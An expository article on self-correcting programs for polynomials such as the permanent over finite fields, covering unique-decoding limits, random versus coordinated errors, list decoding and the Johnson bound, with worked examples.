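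Complexity theorists still use this corrector. Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, prove that a certain class of exponential-time computations contains functions that need circuits of nearly the largest possible size. Their preliminaries include a self-corrector, credited to Gemmell and Sudan, that recovers a polynomial at every input with probability at least 2/3 from a program that is wrong on up to one quarter of inputs. If the program has no errors, the corrector is always right. Their version assumes that the field size grows faster than the square of the degree. But by the conditions above, a field slightly larger than the number of queries is enough, and an error rate of one quarter takes 8d + 4 queries or 64, whichever is larger.

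The table compares the correctors, with δ again standing for 1/2 − ε:

| Method | Queries per round | Field size | Error tolerance | Success probability of one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation on a line | d + 1 | at least d + 2 | 1/(3(d + 1)) | at least 2/3 |
| Decoding on a line, Trevisan's version | 3d | at least 3d + 1 | 1/12 | at least 3/4 |
| Decoding on a line, equal vote | k, well above d + 1 | at least k + 1 | any rate below (1 − d/k)/4 | above 1/2 |
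| Decoding on a curve | k, at least (2d + 1)/δ and at least 4/δ² | at least k + 1 | 1/2 − δ | at least 3/4 |

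## Why is one half the limit for a single guaranteed answer?

In a large enough field, the curve corrector tolerates any fixed error rate below one half. No corrector can tolerate one half itself, because at that rate two different polynomials can fit P equally well.

### Two polynomials and one program

The lines f(t) = 2t + 1 and g(t) = 4t + 6, taken modulo 7, agree at t = 1 and differ at the other six inputs. Let P follow f at three of those six inputs and g at the other three:

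| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| g(t) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| P(t) | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

If the target is f, P is wrong at t = 0, 5 and 6. If the target is g, P is wrong at t = 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a corrector could tolerate three errors out of seven, and someone asks it for the value at t = 0. It would have to return 1 if the target is f and 6 if the target is g, each with probability at least 2/3. But P gives the same answers in both cases, so the corrector behaves the same in both. Its probabilities of returning 1 and 6 would then add up to at least 4/3, which is impossible.

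The argument works for any two different polynomials f and g of degree at most d. Where they agree, P gives their common value. Where they differ, P matches f on half of the inputs and g on the other half (with one extra input in one half if the number is odd). More queries or unlimited computing power would not help, because even the complete table of P's answers fits f and g equally well. At an input where f and g differ, no procedure can guarantee a correct answer with probability above one half.

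The polynomials f and f + 1 differ on every input, so this pair rules out a tolerance of one half in every field. A pair that differs on fewer inputs gives a stricter limit. As the first section showed, adding (x₁ − 1)(x₁ − 2)…(x₁ − d) to f changes its value on exactly a fraction 1 − d/q of inputs, and no other change to a polynomial of the same degree bound affects fewer. With this pair, P's error rate is

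(1 − d/q)/2

whichever polynomial is the target.

Below this rate the conflict cannot arise. If f and g each differed from P on less than a fraction (1 − d/q)/2 of inputs, they would differ from each other on less than 1 − d/q, and no two different polynomials are that close. A search through all polynomials of degree at most d would therefore find exactly one within that distance of P, namely f. So (1 − d/q)/2, half the relative distance, is the exact unique-decoding radius. For degree 100 it depends on the field as follows:

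| Field size q | Relative distance | Unique-decoding radius |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 127 | 21.3% | 10.6% |
| 211 | 52.6% | 26.3% |
| 1,009 | 90.1% | 45.0% |
| 10,007 | 99.0% | 49.5% |

Searching through all polynomials is too slow to be practical. Kim and Kopparty (2017), in *Decoding Reed–Muller Codes over Product Sets*, give an efficient algorithm that takes the full table of P's answers and corrects errors up to half the minimum distance, in time polynomial in the size of the table. It works for every degree below the field size, and also when each variable is restricted to a chosen subset of the field.

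A self-corrector cannot read the full table, but by sampling it can tolerate almost as high an error rate as if it could. The line corrector with weighted votes tolerates error rates up to (1 − d/(q − 1))/2 if it queries every point of the line except x. For the permanent of 2 × 2 matrices modulo 7, this limit is 33.3%, while the radius is 35.7%. Over the field with 10,007 elements, the two figures are almost identical.

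### What a corrector returns past the limit

Suppose a program P for 100 × 100 permanents over the field with 10,007 elements has a sign error in one branch of its code. It returns the determinant on 60% of matrices and the permanent on the other 40%. The determinant is also a polynomial of degree 100, and P differs from it on at most 40% of matrices. The curve corrector tolerates an error rate of 40% with 2,010 queries per round, so it returns the determinant of every matrix with probability as close to 1 as the user likes.

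The original program P was right on at least 40% of matrices, but the corrected program is right only where the determinant and the permanent coincide, which is at most 1% of matrices. The corrector has therefore introduced errors on nearly all the matrices where P was right.

Nothing in the run shows that the corrector is wrong. In a typical round, about 800 of the 2,010 answers disagree with the decoded polynomial, fewer than the 904 that the decoder can correct, and nearly all rounds agree after enough queries. A program that returned the permanent on 60% of matrices and the determinant on 40% would produce the same figures, and in that case the corrector would be right.

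The corrector has met one standard definition of its task. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, in *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube*, define local correction as computing, at a given input, the value of the polynomial closest to the function that the corrector queries. This definition does not require the closest polynomial to be the one the programmer had in mind.

A small increase in the share of matrices handled by the faulty branch can turn complete success into near-complete failure. Any third polynomial of degree at most 100 agrees with the permanent on at most 1% of matrices and with the determinant on at most 1%, so it agrees with P on at most 2%. The polynomial closest to P is therefore either the permanent or the determinant. If the faulty branch handles 49% of matrices, an exhaustive search for the closest polynomial finds the permanent, and every corrected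 answer is right. If the branch handles 51%, the search finds the determinant, and at least 99% of corrected answers are wrong.

A user can still learn something by comparing the corrected answers with P's own answers on random inputs. Let s be the fraction on which they differ. If the corrector found f, then P's error rate is s. If it found some other polynomial g, then f and g differ on at least 1 − d/q of inputs, and P follows g on all but a fraction s. P's error rate is then at least

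1 − d/q − s.

In this example, if s = 40%, P is wrong either on 40% of inputs or on at least 59%. If s = 5%, P is wrong either on 5% or on at least 94%. So when s is small, the only alternative is that P is wrong on nearly all inputs. A user with good reason to think that P is right on even one input in ten can rule out the 94% case, but that reason has to come from something other than P's answers.

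### What the argument assumes

The procedure in the argument uses only one fact about f, that its degree is at most d. Someone who also knew the correct value at a single input where f and g differ could tell which was the target. A known property of f could also distinguish them. For example, swapping two rows of a matrix leaves its permanent unchanged but changes the sign of its determinant, so a user who knows this about the permanent can reject the determinant.

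The argument also lets an adversary choose where P errs and what it answers there, so that the wrong answers follow a second low-degree polynomial. If the errors are not chosen this way, there may be no second polynomial close to P, even when P is wrong on more than half of its inputs. Kumar and Ron-Zewi note that codes can in general tolerate roughly twice as many random errors as adversarial ones.

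Finally, the corrector must return a single answer. If it could return a short list, it could include both f and g, and the target would be on the list either way. In a large field, dropping any one of these assumptions makes it possible to tolerate error rates above one half.

### Small fields

The limit of one half applies when the field is much larger than the polynomials' degree. In a small field, two different polynomials can agree on a much larger fraction of points, so the limit is lower.

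A linear function over the field with two elements, 0 and 1, adds up a chosen set of the input bits modulo 2. The difference between two different linear functions is the sum of some nonempty set of bits, which is 1 for exactly half of all inputs. The relative distance is therefore 1/2, and the unique-decoding radius is 1/4.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's corrector for linear functions works like the one for remainders in the first section. It draws a random input r and returns P(x + r) − P(r). Both answers are right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which exceeds one half when ε is below 1/4, so two queries per round suffice for every error rate up to the limit.

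The program P(x) = x₁x₂, which returns 1 only when the first two bits are both 1, shows what happens at an error rate of one quarter. It differs from the zero function on the quarter of inputs that begin with 11, and from the linear function x₁ on the quarter that begin with 10. At an input that begins with 10, the zero function gives 0 and x₁ gives 1. The corrector returns 0 for half of all choices of r and 1 for the other half, so the vote favors neither answer.

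The same limit applies to messages sent as bits. *Binary Codes with Resilience Beyond 1/4 via Interaction* notes that binary codes have a distance of at most 1/2, so a one-way message survives only if the channel flips at most half that distance, or a quarter of the bits. The paper's protocol tolerates more errors by letting the receiver send a short message back. The sender knows the original message and can adjust what it sends next based on the reply, which a program with fixed answers cannot do.

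Over the two-element field, the error tolerance is far lower for higher degrees. The formula 1 − d/q applies only when d is below q, which leaves only degree 1. The product x₁x₂…x_d of d different bits is 1 only when all of them are 1, so it differs from the zero polynomial on a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of inputs. Amireddy and colleagues recall that no two different polynomials of degree at most d are closer than this. The unique-decoding radius is half that distance, which is about 0.05% of inputs for degree 10 and a fraction 4 · 10⁻³¹ for degree 100. In a large field, even plain interpolation on a line tolerates 3% for degree 10.

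The distance is small because the allowed inputs are restricted, and allowing more output values does not increase it. Amireddy and colleagues study polynomials whose inputs are bits but whose values can lie in any commutative group, meaning any set with a well-behaved addition, such as the real numbers. The distance is still 2⁻ᵈ. At degree 1 they correct error rates up to nearly 1/4, but two queries no longer suffice in general. Adding the bits 1 and 1 as ordinary numbers gives 2, which is not a valid input, so the corrector cannot always query x + r. Their corrector combines the answers at carefully chosen inputs and needs roughly log n queries for n bits. They cite an earlier lower bound showing that this is close to optimal over large fields such as the real numbers.

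### The permanent modulo a fixed prime

These small distances leave open whether the permanent modulo a fixed odd prime p, such as 3, is hard to compute for most matrices. Computing it for every matrix is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem modulo p. Complexity theorists call this class of counting problems MOD_pP and widely believe that its hardest members have no efficient algorithm. Modulo 2, the permanent is easy to compute because −1 equals 1, so the permanent equals the determinant.

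The correctors from the previous sections cannot answer this question. An n × n permanent has degree n, which soon exceeds p, and a line modulo 3 has only two points besides x. A larger field containing the integers modulo 3 would provide more points, but P accepts only matrices with entries 0, 1 and 2.

A better choice of queries would not be enough either. Consider the polynomial

g(A) = per(A) + A[1, 1] · A[2, 2] · … · A[n, n],

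which counts the product along the diagonal twice. Like the permanent, it has degree n and is linear in each row. Modulo 3, it differs from the permanent only when no diagonal entry is zero, which happens for a fraction (2/3)ⁿ of matrices. For n = 30, that is about five matrices in a million. A corrector that uses only the degree of the permanent, or its linearity in each row, can therefore tolerate errors on fewer than three matrices in a million.

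This leaves open whether computing the permanent on 99% of all n × n matrices is MOD_pP-hard for a fixed prime p, a question Ghasemi and colleagues state in their December 2025 paper. They note that Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved average-case hardness over a fixed field, but for a non-uniform distribution of matrices. Much stronger results are known for large primes. *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010) states that computing the permanent is hard even on a small fraction α of matrices, if α shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n and the prime exceeds (3n/α)². For n = 100 and α = 10%, the prime must exceed nine million.

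The lack of a suitable corrector rules out only one way to prove that the permanent modulo 3 is hard. It is not evidence that the permanent modulo 3 is easy on most matrices, and the permanent has properties that g lacks. *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* (2025) describes a similar obstacle for functions with yes-or-no values, where the usual tools for large fields do not apply directly, and proposes studying random noise instead.

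As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have answered the question, but mathematicians have settled a companion conjecture from the same paper. The conjecture was that the permanent of a random n × n matrix over a fixed field of odd size q is zero with probability close to 1/q, as it would be if all values were equally likely. In *Permanents of random matrices over finite fields*, Hunter, Kwan and Sauermann (2026) proved that when n is at least 3, the probability lies between 1/q and 1/q + C/q³ for some constant C. These bounds are tight when q is large but not when q is 3.

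Sun, Yang and Zeng (2026) then proved the conjecture in *Asymptotic Uniformity of Permanents of Random Matrices over Finite Fields*. They fix all rows but the last, so the permanent is a sum of the last row's entries, each multiplied by the permanent of a smaller matrix. If any of these smaller permanents is nonzero, a random last row makes every value of the sum equally likely. They show that the chance that all of them are zero is at most a constant times (log n)/n.

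This means a program that always answers 0 is right on only about a third of large matrices modulo 3, whereas for the determinant it would be right on about 44%. An even distribution of values does not show that a cleverer program must fail, because the top-left entry of a random matrix also takes every value equally often and is easy to read off.

A second advance came in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. It implies that no algebraic circuit of polynomial size (a sequence of polynomially many additions and multiplications) computes the permanent. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) states that the bounds hold over every field in which 1 + 1 is not zero, including the integers modulo 3. But the bounds concern circuits that compute the permanent exactly, as a polynomial, while the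 open question is about programs of any kind that may fail on 1% of matrices. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that no one has ruled out even a polynomial-time algorithm for counting the solutions of NP problems, and hence for computing the permanent of every matrix of zeros and ones.

For some other problems, small fields are no obstacle. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) shows how to turn a program that multiplies two n × n matrices correctly on only a fraction α of inputs into a procedure that succeeds on every input with probability at least 2/3. If the program takes time T, the procedure takes time proportional to (T + n²)/α. This works over every finite field, including the one with two elements. But each entry of a matrix product is a polynomial of degree 2 however large the matrices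 are, and multiplying both sides by a random vector is a quick way to check a proposed product. The degree of the permanent grows with the matrix, and nobody knows a comparably simple check for its value.

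## Does the limit still hold when the errors are not coordinated?

The one-half limit applies only when the wrong answers follow a second low-degree polynomial. If the wrong answers are independent random values, f is almost always the only low-degree polynomial that fits P well, even when P is wrong on far more than half of its inputs.

The curve corrector's random queries randomise where the wrong answers fall, but they do not change what P returns there, so the errors can remain coordinated. In the program with the sign error, every wrong answer is a determinant, so the wrong answers along any line or curve all lie on one polynomial.

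### Counting the rivals

Suppose a corrector has values at 100 points of a line over the field with 10,007 elements, and the target polynomial p has degree at most 5. Thirty values are right, and the other 70 are independent, uniformly random field elements. Berlekamp–Welch decoding corrects at most 47 wrong values here. A rival is another polynomial of degree at most 5 that matches at least 30 of the 100 values, and so fits the data as well as p does.

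A rival equals p at no more than 5 points. It therefore matches at most 5 of the right values and must match at least 25 of the random ones. A fixed polynomial matches any 25 particular random values with probability q⁻²⁵. There are C(70, 25), or about 6.5 · 10¹⁸, ways to choose 25 of the 70 random values, and there are q⁶ polynomials of degree at most 5. The expected number of rivals is therefore at most

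q⁶ · C(70, 25) · q⁻²⁵ ≈ 6 · 10⁻⁵⁸.

The probability that any rival exists is no larger than this, so p is almost certainly the only candidate, although 70% of the values are wrong. The calculation does not depend on where the random values are, so p would still almost certainly have no rival if an adversary chose all 70 places. But if the adversary also chose the values, it could make all 70 match another polynomial, which would then fit much better than p.

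Suppose c values are right. Pick any c of the 100 points, and let j be the number of them with right values. A rival can match at most 5 right values, so it can match all c chosen points only if j is at most 5. Exactly q⁶⁻ʲ polynomials match those j values, and each matches the other c − j values with probability q^(−(c − j)). The expected number of rivals is therefore at most C(100, c) · q^(6 − c). For c = 10 this is about 0.002, so p usually has no rival even with 90 wrong values. For c = 9 the bound is about 2, which no longer rules rivals out. With only six right values, rivals are certain, because some polynomial of degree at most 5 passes through any six points.

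### How general the result is

Rudra and Uurtamo (2010), in *Two Theorems in List Decoding*, prove a version for every error-correcting code. In their model, an adversary chooses the places of the errors, but the wrong values there are random. Let γ be a small margin, k the number of values in a codeword, and q the number of possible values at each place. If q is at least 2^(6/γ) and k is at least 3/γ, the code tolerates any share of such errors up to its relative distance minus γ, which is almost twice the worst-case limit of half the distance. For all but a fraction q^(−γk/6) of error patterns, the original codeword is the only one that differs from the data in that share of places or fewer.

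The margin γ can be small only if the field is very large. With 10,007 elements, the condition on q requires γ to be at least 0.45, which removes nearly all of the gain. Their corollary for polynomials in one variable is more useful here. It requires q to exceed both k and (k/(d + 1))² and covers up to k − 4(d + 1) wrong values, or 76 in the example. For all but a tiny fraction of error patterns, p is then the only polynomial that matches 4(d + 1) or more of the values.

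Some condition on the number of possible values is necessary. Rudra and Uurtamo show that certain codes with a moderate number of possible values have a codeword for which most error patterns leave a second codeword within range, even when the number of errors is less than the full distance.

When there are only two possible values, the only wrong answer is the other bit, so an adversary who chooses where the errors occur also chooses what the wrong answers are. The limit of one quarter for linear functions of bits therefore still applies. The limit disappears if the locations of the errors are random as well. Suppose a random process flips each of P's answers with probability 40%, and the answers then stay fixed. The corrector that returns P(x + r) − P(r) is right when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens for about 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of choices of r. If there are enough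 input bits, a majority vote over choices of r therefore recovers f at every input, although the error rate is far above one quarter.

### From one line to a whole program

Goldreich and colleagues prove a similar result for all of P's inputs at once. Let P equal f on an arbitrary fraction α of inputs, with α at least 2(d + 1)/q, and let its other values be independent and uniformly random. Then f is the only polynomial of degree at most d that agrees with P on a fraction α/2 or more of inputs, with probability at least

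1 − exp(mᵈ · log₂ q − α² · q^(m − 2)),

where m is the number of variables. The bound says nothing for one or two variables, because α² · q^(m − 2) is then at most 1. It is extremely strong for the 100 × 100 permanent over the field with 10,007 elements, where m is 10,000. The first term in the exponent has about 400 digits and the second about 40,000. A program that is right on only 2.02% of matrices and random on the rest therefore still determines the permanent.

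Knowing that f is the only candidate does not provide a way to compute it. At an error rate of 70%, the curve corrector's decoder nearly always reports failure, because it cannot correct that many wrong values.

At low degrees, plain interpolation works if the corrector accepts the most common result without requiring a majority. Suppose f has degree 5 and several variables, and P is right on 30% of inputs and random on the rest. All six answers in a round are right with probability 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If any of them is random, the interpolated result is uniformly random, because every coefficient in the interpolation formula is nonzero. In 100,000 rounds, f(x) gets about 83 votes and every other value about 10, so the corrector returns f(x). If the wrong answers instead came from a second degree-5 polynomial, that polynomial's value at x would get far more votes than f(x), and the method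 would fail.

At degree 100, the probability that all the answers are right falls to about 10⁻⁵³, so the corrector needs a decoder that can handle more errors. List decoding, covered in the next section, finds p in the 100-point example, but it also tolerates only a limited number of errors. Rudra and Uurtamo note that Kiayias and Yung proposed cryptosystems based on the difficulty of recovering a polynomial when random errors exceed that limit. The data can still determine the polynomial in that case, but known general methods take exponential time to find it.

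### Mixing random and coordinated errors

Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors*, study data with both kinds of error. Of at most e wrong values, an adversary chooses up to e₀ as it likes. It also chooses the places of the others, whose values are then uniformly random and independent of the rest. For k values of a polynomial of degree at most d, the limit for a unique answer is essentially

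e₀ + e ≤ k − d − 1.

An adversarial error counts twice, in both e₀ and e, because it takes a match away from p and can give one to a rival, while a random error only takes one away from p. If all the errors are adversarial, the condition becomes k ≥ d + 2e + 1, the one for Berlekamp–Welch decoding. If none are, e can be almost twice as large.

In the 100-point example the limit is 94, so 24 of the 70 errors can be coordinated. A rival that matches those 24 errors and equals p at 5 correct points has 29 matches, one fewer than p. It ties with p only if it also matches one of the 46 random values, which has a probability of about 0.5%. With 25 coordinated errors, the rival has 30 matches whatever the random values are.

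Brakensiek and colleagues prove that the adversary can always arrange such a tie beyond the limit. Below the limit, their guarantee of a unique answer requires a margin of γk. If e₀ + e is at most k − d − 1 − γk and the field has q > 2^(4/γ) elements, then p is the only polynomial within e errors of the data, except with probability at most q^(−γk/2).

They also give a fast decoder for interleaved codes, in which each point carries the values of s different polynomials. A program that computes three polynomials on every input, and usually gets all three wrong on the same inputs, would produce such data. The decoder extends Berlekamp–Welch by using a single error locator E for all s polynomials. For one polynomial with 100 points and 70 errors, there are 100 equations for 147 unknown coefficients. Three polynomials give 300 equations for 299 unknowns, because they share the 71 coefficients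 of E. These equations determine the solution up to a constant factor if enough of them are independent, which is likely when the errors are random.

The decoder corrects up to

e ≤ s/(s + 1) · (k − d − 1)

errors, of which up to k − d − 1 − e can be adversarial, with probability at least 1 − e/q. With s = 3, it handles all 70 errors in the example, including 24 adversarial ones, with probability at least 99.3%. Its running time is nearly linear in k.

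Two other papers analyse similar mixtures for codes built from fractions. *Simultaneous Rational Function Codes* (2025) treats quotients of polynomials, and *Simultaneous Rational Number Codes* (2025) treats ordinary fractions. Both hold the errors fixed at some of the corrupted positions and let the rest vary at random.

### Systematic mistakes

Most faulty programs make errors that are neither random nor chosen by an adversary. Whether the one-half limit still holds for them depends on how many of the wrong answers a single polynomial of degree at most d can match.

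Some ordinary bugs produce a rival polynomial. A program that times out on 60% of inputs and returns 0 for them agrees with the zero polynomial there, so the curve corrector returns 0 for every input. A program that reads its input with a fixed offset v returns f(y + v) instead of f(y), and f(y + v) is also a polynomial of degree at most d in y. A user who notices the timeouts can easily correct for them by treating every 0 as a missing answer. This leaves only correct values, though it also discards the few correct zeros.

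Errors that follow a fixed rule can also be as harmless as random ones. Suppose a program for 100 × 100 permanents over the field with 10,007 elements returns the square of the permanent on 60% of matrices and the correct value on the rest. The square has degree 200, so a polynomial of degree at most 100 agrees with it on at most 2% of matrices. Any such polynomial other than the permanent therefore agrees with the program on at most 3% of matrices, while the permanent agrees with it on at least 40%. This argument depends on knowing the degree. If the user knew only that the degree was at most 200, the square would also be a candidate, and it would agree with the program on more matrices than the permanent does.

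Several unrelated bugs do less damage than one large bug. Suppose the permanent program is right on 40% of matrices and has six faulty branches, each handling 10% of matrices and following a different polynomial of degree at most 100. Each faulty polynomial matches the program on its own 10%, plus at most 1% for each of the other six polynomials, for a total of at most 16%. The permanent is still the closest polynomial, although the program is wrong on 60% of matrices. Goldreich and colleagues describe data of this kind as having several simple explanations, each covering part of it.

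### Errors correlated across queries

Errors can be correlated in their locations, their values, or both. If a bug affects a whole region of inputs, only the error locations are correlated, and the curve corrector already handles this by scattering its queries. Brakensiek and colleagues mention that engineers first used interleaving for a similar purpose, to disperse bursts of transmission errors.

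Correlated content is more dangerous, and the corrector can create it if P's answers depend on earlier queries. Suppose a faulty cache often makes P return the answer to the previous query. If the corrector queries a line in the order t = 1, 2, 3, …, a stale answer at t is p(t − 1), so the stale answers all lie on one polynomial of degree at most d. If 70 of 100 answers are stale, Berlekamp–Welch decoding finds that polynomial and returns p(−1) = f(x − r) instead of f(x). The direction r changes from round to round, so these wrong results usually differ and the vote has no clear winner. Shuffling the queries within each round breaks the pattern, and p is then almost certainly the only polynomial of degree at most d that matches 30 of the answers.

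The content of the answers can also help when every one is slightly wrong. The error rate is then 100%, but a value that is off by 3 still carries information about the right one. *List Decoding Reed–Solomon Codes in the Lee, Euclidean, and Other Metrics* (Peikert and Veliche Hostetler, 2025) measures errors by their size, working modulo a prime. For large fields and moderately large errors, its algorithm can list all polynomials within a root-mean-square error of about k/(4.13 · d). With k = 100 points and degree d = 5, that is about 4.8, so every value could be off by 4 and p would still be on the list. The algorithm can handle higher degrees with random Gaussian errors than with errors of similar size chosen by an adversary.

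## How does list decoding go past one half?

A list decoder returns every polynomial that fits the data well enough, so it never has to choose between two that fit equally well. Elias and Wozencraft proposed the idea independently in the late 1950s. In one variable, the decoder receives k points (tᵢ, yᵢ) with different tᵢ, a degree d and a number A. It must find every candidate, meaning every polynomial p of degree at most d that passes through at least A of the points. If the values come from querying a program P at points along a line, and P is right at A or more of them, the target polynomial is on the list, whatever P's wrong answers are.

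List decoding is useful only if the list is short and the decoder can find it without trying every polynomial, and one sum controls both conditions.

### How many polynomials can fit

The previous section's example had 100 points, a polynomial of degree at most 5, and 30 correct values. Suppose several different polynomials of degree at most 5 each pass through at least 30 of the points. Any two share at most 5 points, so the first covers at least 30 points, the second at least 25 more, the third at least 20 more, and the next three at least 15, 10 and 5 more. Six polynomials would need at least 105 points, but there are only 100, so the list has at most five candidates.

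In general, there are fewer than s candidates whenever

A + (A − d) + (A − 2d) + … + (A − (s − 1)d) > k.

The left side comes from inclusion–exclusion, stopped after the pairwise terms. It adds A points for each of the s sets, then subtracts d, an upper bound on the overlap between two sets, for each of the s(s − 1)/2 pairs.

A simpler bound follows for larger agreements. Let α = A/k be the fraction of points that each candidate must match. If α is at least √(2d/k), then d is at most α²k/2, and the sum is at least

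k · (sα − s(s − 1)α²/4).

For s = 2/α this equals k(1 + α/2), which is more than k, so there are fewer than 2/α candidates. (When 2/α is not a whole number, rounding it up gives the same conclusion.) If d = k/100, the condition holds for candidates that match at least 14.2% of the points, and there are at most 14 of them.

### A curve through all the points

Berlekamp–Welch decoding fits the curve E(t)·y − N(t) = 0 through the data. Because y appears only to the first power, the curve can contain the graph of only one polynomial. Sudan's 1997 algorithm allows higher powers of y, so its curve can contain several graphs. Ar, Lipton, Rubinfeld and Sudan had shown in 1992 how to extract polynomials from data that lie on a low-degree curve. Sudan then observed that any k data points lie on such a curve, because a curve of modest degree has enough free coefficients to pass through them.

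The algorithm works as follows:

1. Write Q(t, y) = Q₀(t) + Q₁(t)·y + Q₂(t)·y² + …, where Qⱼ has unknown coefficients and degree at most A − 1 − jd. Stop when this number becomes negative.
2. For each of the k points, write down the linear equation Q(tᵢ, yᵢ) = 0. Find a solution in which the coefficients are not all zero.
3. Factor Q. For every factor of the form y − p(t), keep the polynomial p.
4. Discard any p that has degree above d or passes through fewer than A points. Return the rest.

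A solution exists if there are more coefficients than equations. Q₀ has A coefficients, Q₁ has A − d, Q₂ has A − 2d, and so on, so the total is the same sum that limits the length of the list. In the 100-point example, Q has 30 + 25 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 105 coefficients, and there are 100 equations.

To see why step 3 finds every candidate, let p be a polynomial of degree at most d that passes through at least A points, and substitute p(t) for y in Q. Each term Qⱼ(t)·p(t)ʲ has degree at most (A − 1 − jd) + jd = A − 1, so Q(t, p(t)) has degree at most A − 1 in t. It is zero at every tᵢ where p passes through the data, because there it equals Q(tᵢ, yᵢ). Since it has at least A roots and degree at most A − 1, it must be the zero polynomial.

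We can treat Q as a polynomial in y whose coefficients are polynomials in t. Dividing Q by y − p(t) leaves the remainder Q(t, p(t)), which is zero, so y − p(t) divides Q. In the example, Q has degree at most 5 in y and therefore at most five such factors, which agrees with the bound on the list size.

Factoring is the only step that goes beyond linear algebra. Kumar and Ron-Zewi use 1980s methods by Kaltofen and by Lenstra that factor two-variable polynomials over finite fields in polynomial time. The algorithm then finds the target in the 100-point example even if an adversary chooses all 70 wrong values, while Berlekamp–Welch can handle at most 47.

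### Two candidates from one table

The program that defeated every single-answer corrector makes a good test. Modulo 7, it followed f(t) = 2t + 1 at some inputs and g(t) = 4t + 6 at others:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(t) | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Each line passes through four of the seven points. With d = 1 and A = 4, Q has 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 coefficients and must satisfy seven equations. One solution is

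Q(t, y) = y² + ty + t² + 2t + 6.

At t = 5, for instance, P returns 5, and Q(5, 5) = 25 + 25 + 25 + 10 + 6 = 91, which is 0 modulo 7.

We can factor this Q with the quadratic formula. Its discriminant is t² − 4(t² + 2t + 6), which equals 4t² + 6t + 4 = (2t + 5)² modulo 7. The two roots are therefore y = (−t + 2t + 5)/2 and y = (−t − 2t − 5)/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 7 is the same as multiplying by 4, so the roots are 4t + 6 and 2t + 1. Thus Q = (y − f(t))(y − g(t)), and the decoder returns both lines.

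The equations have other solutions, but each is this Q multiplied by some a + bt + cy, because f and g both match enough data points that their factors must divide every solution. The extra factor can add a false candidate. If it is y, for example, step 3 also produces the zero polynomial, which step 4 removes because it matches the data only at t = 3.

The same thing happens whenever half of the data follow a polynomial p₁ and the other half follow p₂. Q then has the factors y − p₁ and y − p₂, so factoring Q recovers both polynomials. For the permanent program with the sign error, the list on a typical line would include both the permanent and the determinant, without showing which one the programmer wanted.

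### Making the curve vanish several times

Sudan's paper suggested going further and tolerating an error rate of 1 − √(d/k), at which the list was already known to have polynomial length. Guruswami and Sudan achieved this in 1999 by imposing stronger conditions on Q at each point.

Q vanishes r times at a point if, once the origin is moved there, Q has no terms of total degree below r. For r = 2, the constant term and the two linear terms must all be zero. This takes three equations and usually makes the curve Q = 0 cross itself at the point. In general, vanishing r times takes r(r + 1)/2 equations per point.

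In return, each match counts r times. Suppose p passes through (tᵢ, yᵢ). Then p(t) − yᵢ is a multiple of t − tᵢ, so every term that remains in Q(t, p(t)) is divisible by (t − tᵢ)ʳ. A candidate with A matches therefore gives Q(t, p(t)) at least rA roots, counted with multiplicity. The degree of Q(t, p(t)) can now be as high as rA − 1, and the argument still shows that y − p(t) divides Q. A suitable Q exists if

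rA + (rA − d) + (rA − 2d) + … > k · r(r + 1)/2,

where the left side includes all the positive terms.

The left side is roughly (rA)²/(2d). When r is large, the right side is roughly kr²/2, so the condition becomes A > √(dk). With r = 1, the same approximation gives A > √(2dk). The bound improves because vanishing r times at a point requires only about r²/2 equations, while the number of available coefficients grows by a factor of r².

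A line over the field with 10,007 elements has room for 10,000 queries. For degree 100, the exact condition gives:

| Method | Matches needed | Wrong values tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Berlekamp–Welch | 5,051 | 49.5% |
| Q vanishes once | 1,365 | 86.4% |
| Q vanishes twice | 1,201 | 88.0% |
| Q vanishes 5 times | 1,086 | 89.1% |
| Q vanishes 10 times | 1,044 | 89.6% |
| Q vanishes 450 times | 1,001 | 90.0% |

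Most of the gain comes early. Going from 10 to 450 adds less than half a percentage point and raises the number of equations from 550,000 to more than a billion. Plain Gaussian elimination would be too slow for that many, but Kumar and Ron-Zewi describe implementations that run in nearly linear time.

The advantage over unique decoding depends on d/k:

| d/k | Unique decoding | Q vanishes once | Q vanishes many times |
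|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 29.3% |
| 1/4 | 37.5% | 41.7% | 50% |
| 1/10 | 45% | 60% | 68.4% |
| 1/100 | 49.5% | 86.4% | 90% |
| 1/1,000 | 49.95% | 95.6% | 96.8% |

The Guruswami–Sudan algorithm always tolerates more errors than unique decoding, but it tolerates an error rate above one half only when the degree d is less than a quarter of the number of points k. Sudan's original algorithm needs d to be less than a sixth of k. Because a corrector can lower d/k by querying more points, list decoding can tolerate any fixed error rate below 100% in a large enough field.

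### The Johnson bound

The error rate 1 − √(d/k) is the Johnson bound for this problem. Below this rate, the list is short regardless of the decoding algorithm.

Suppose there are L candidates, each matching at least a fraction α of the k points. Go through the points one at a time and count the pairs of candidates that both match the data there. On average at least αL candidates match at a point. The number of pairs is smallest when the matches are spread evenly, so the total over all points is at least k · αL(αL − 1)/2. But each of the L(L − 1)/2 pairs of candidates can agree at no more than d points. Comparing the two counts and rearranging gives

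L ≤ (α − d/k)/(α² − d/k),

provided α² is greater than d/k.

For d/k = 1/100, the formula allows at most 11 candidates if each matches 15% of the points, 47 at 11%, and 452 at 10.1%. At 10%, the denominator is zero, so the formula gives no bound.

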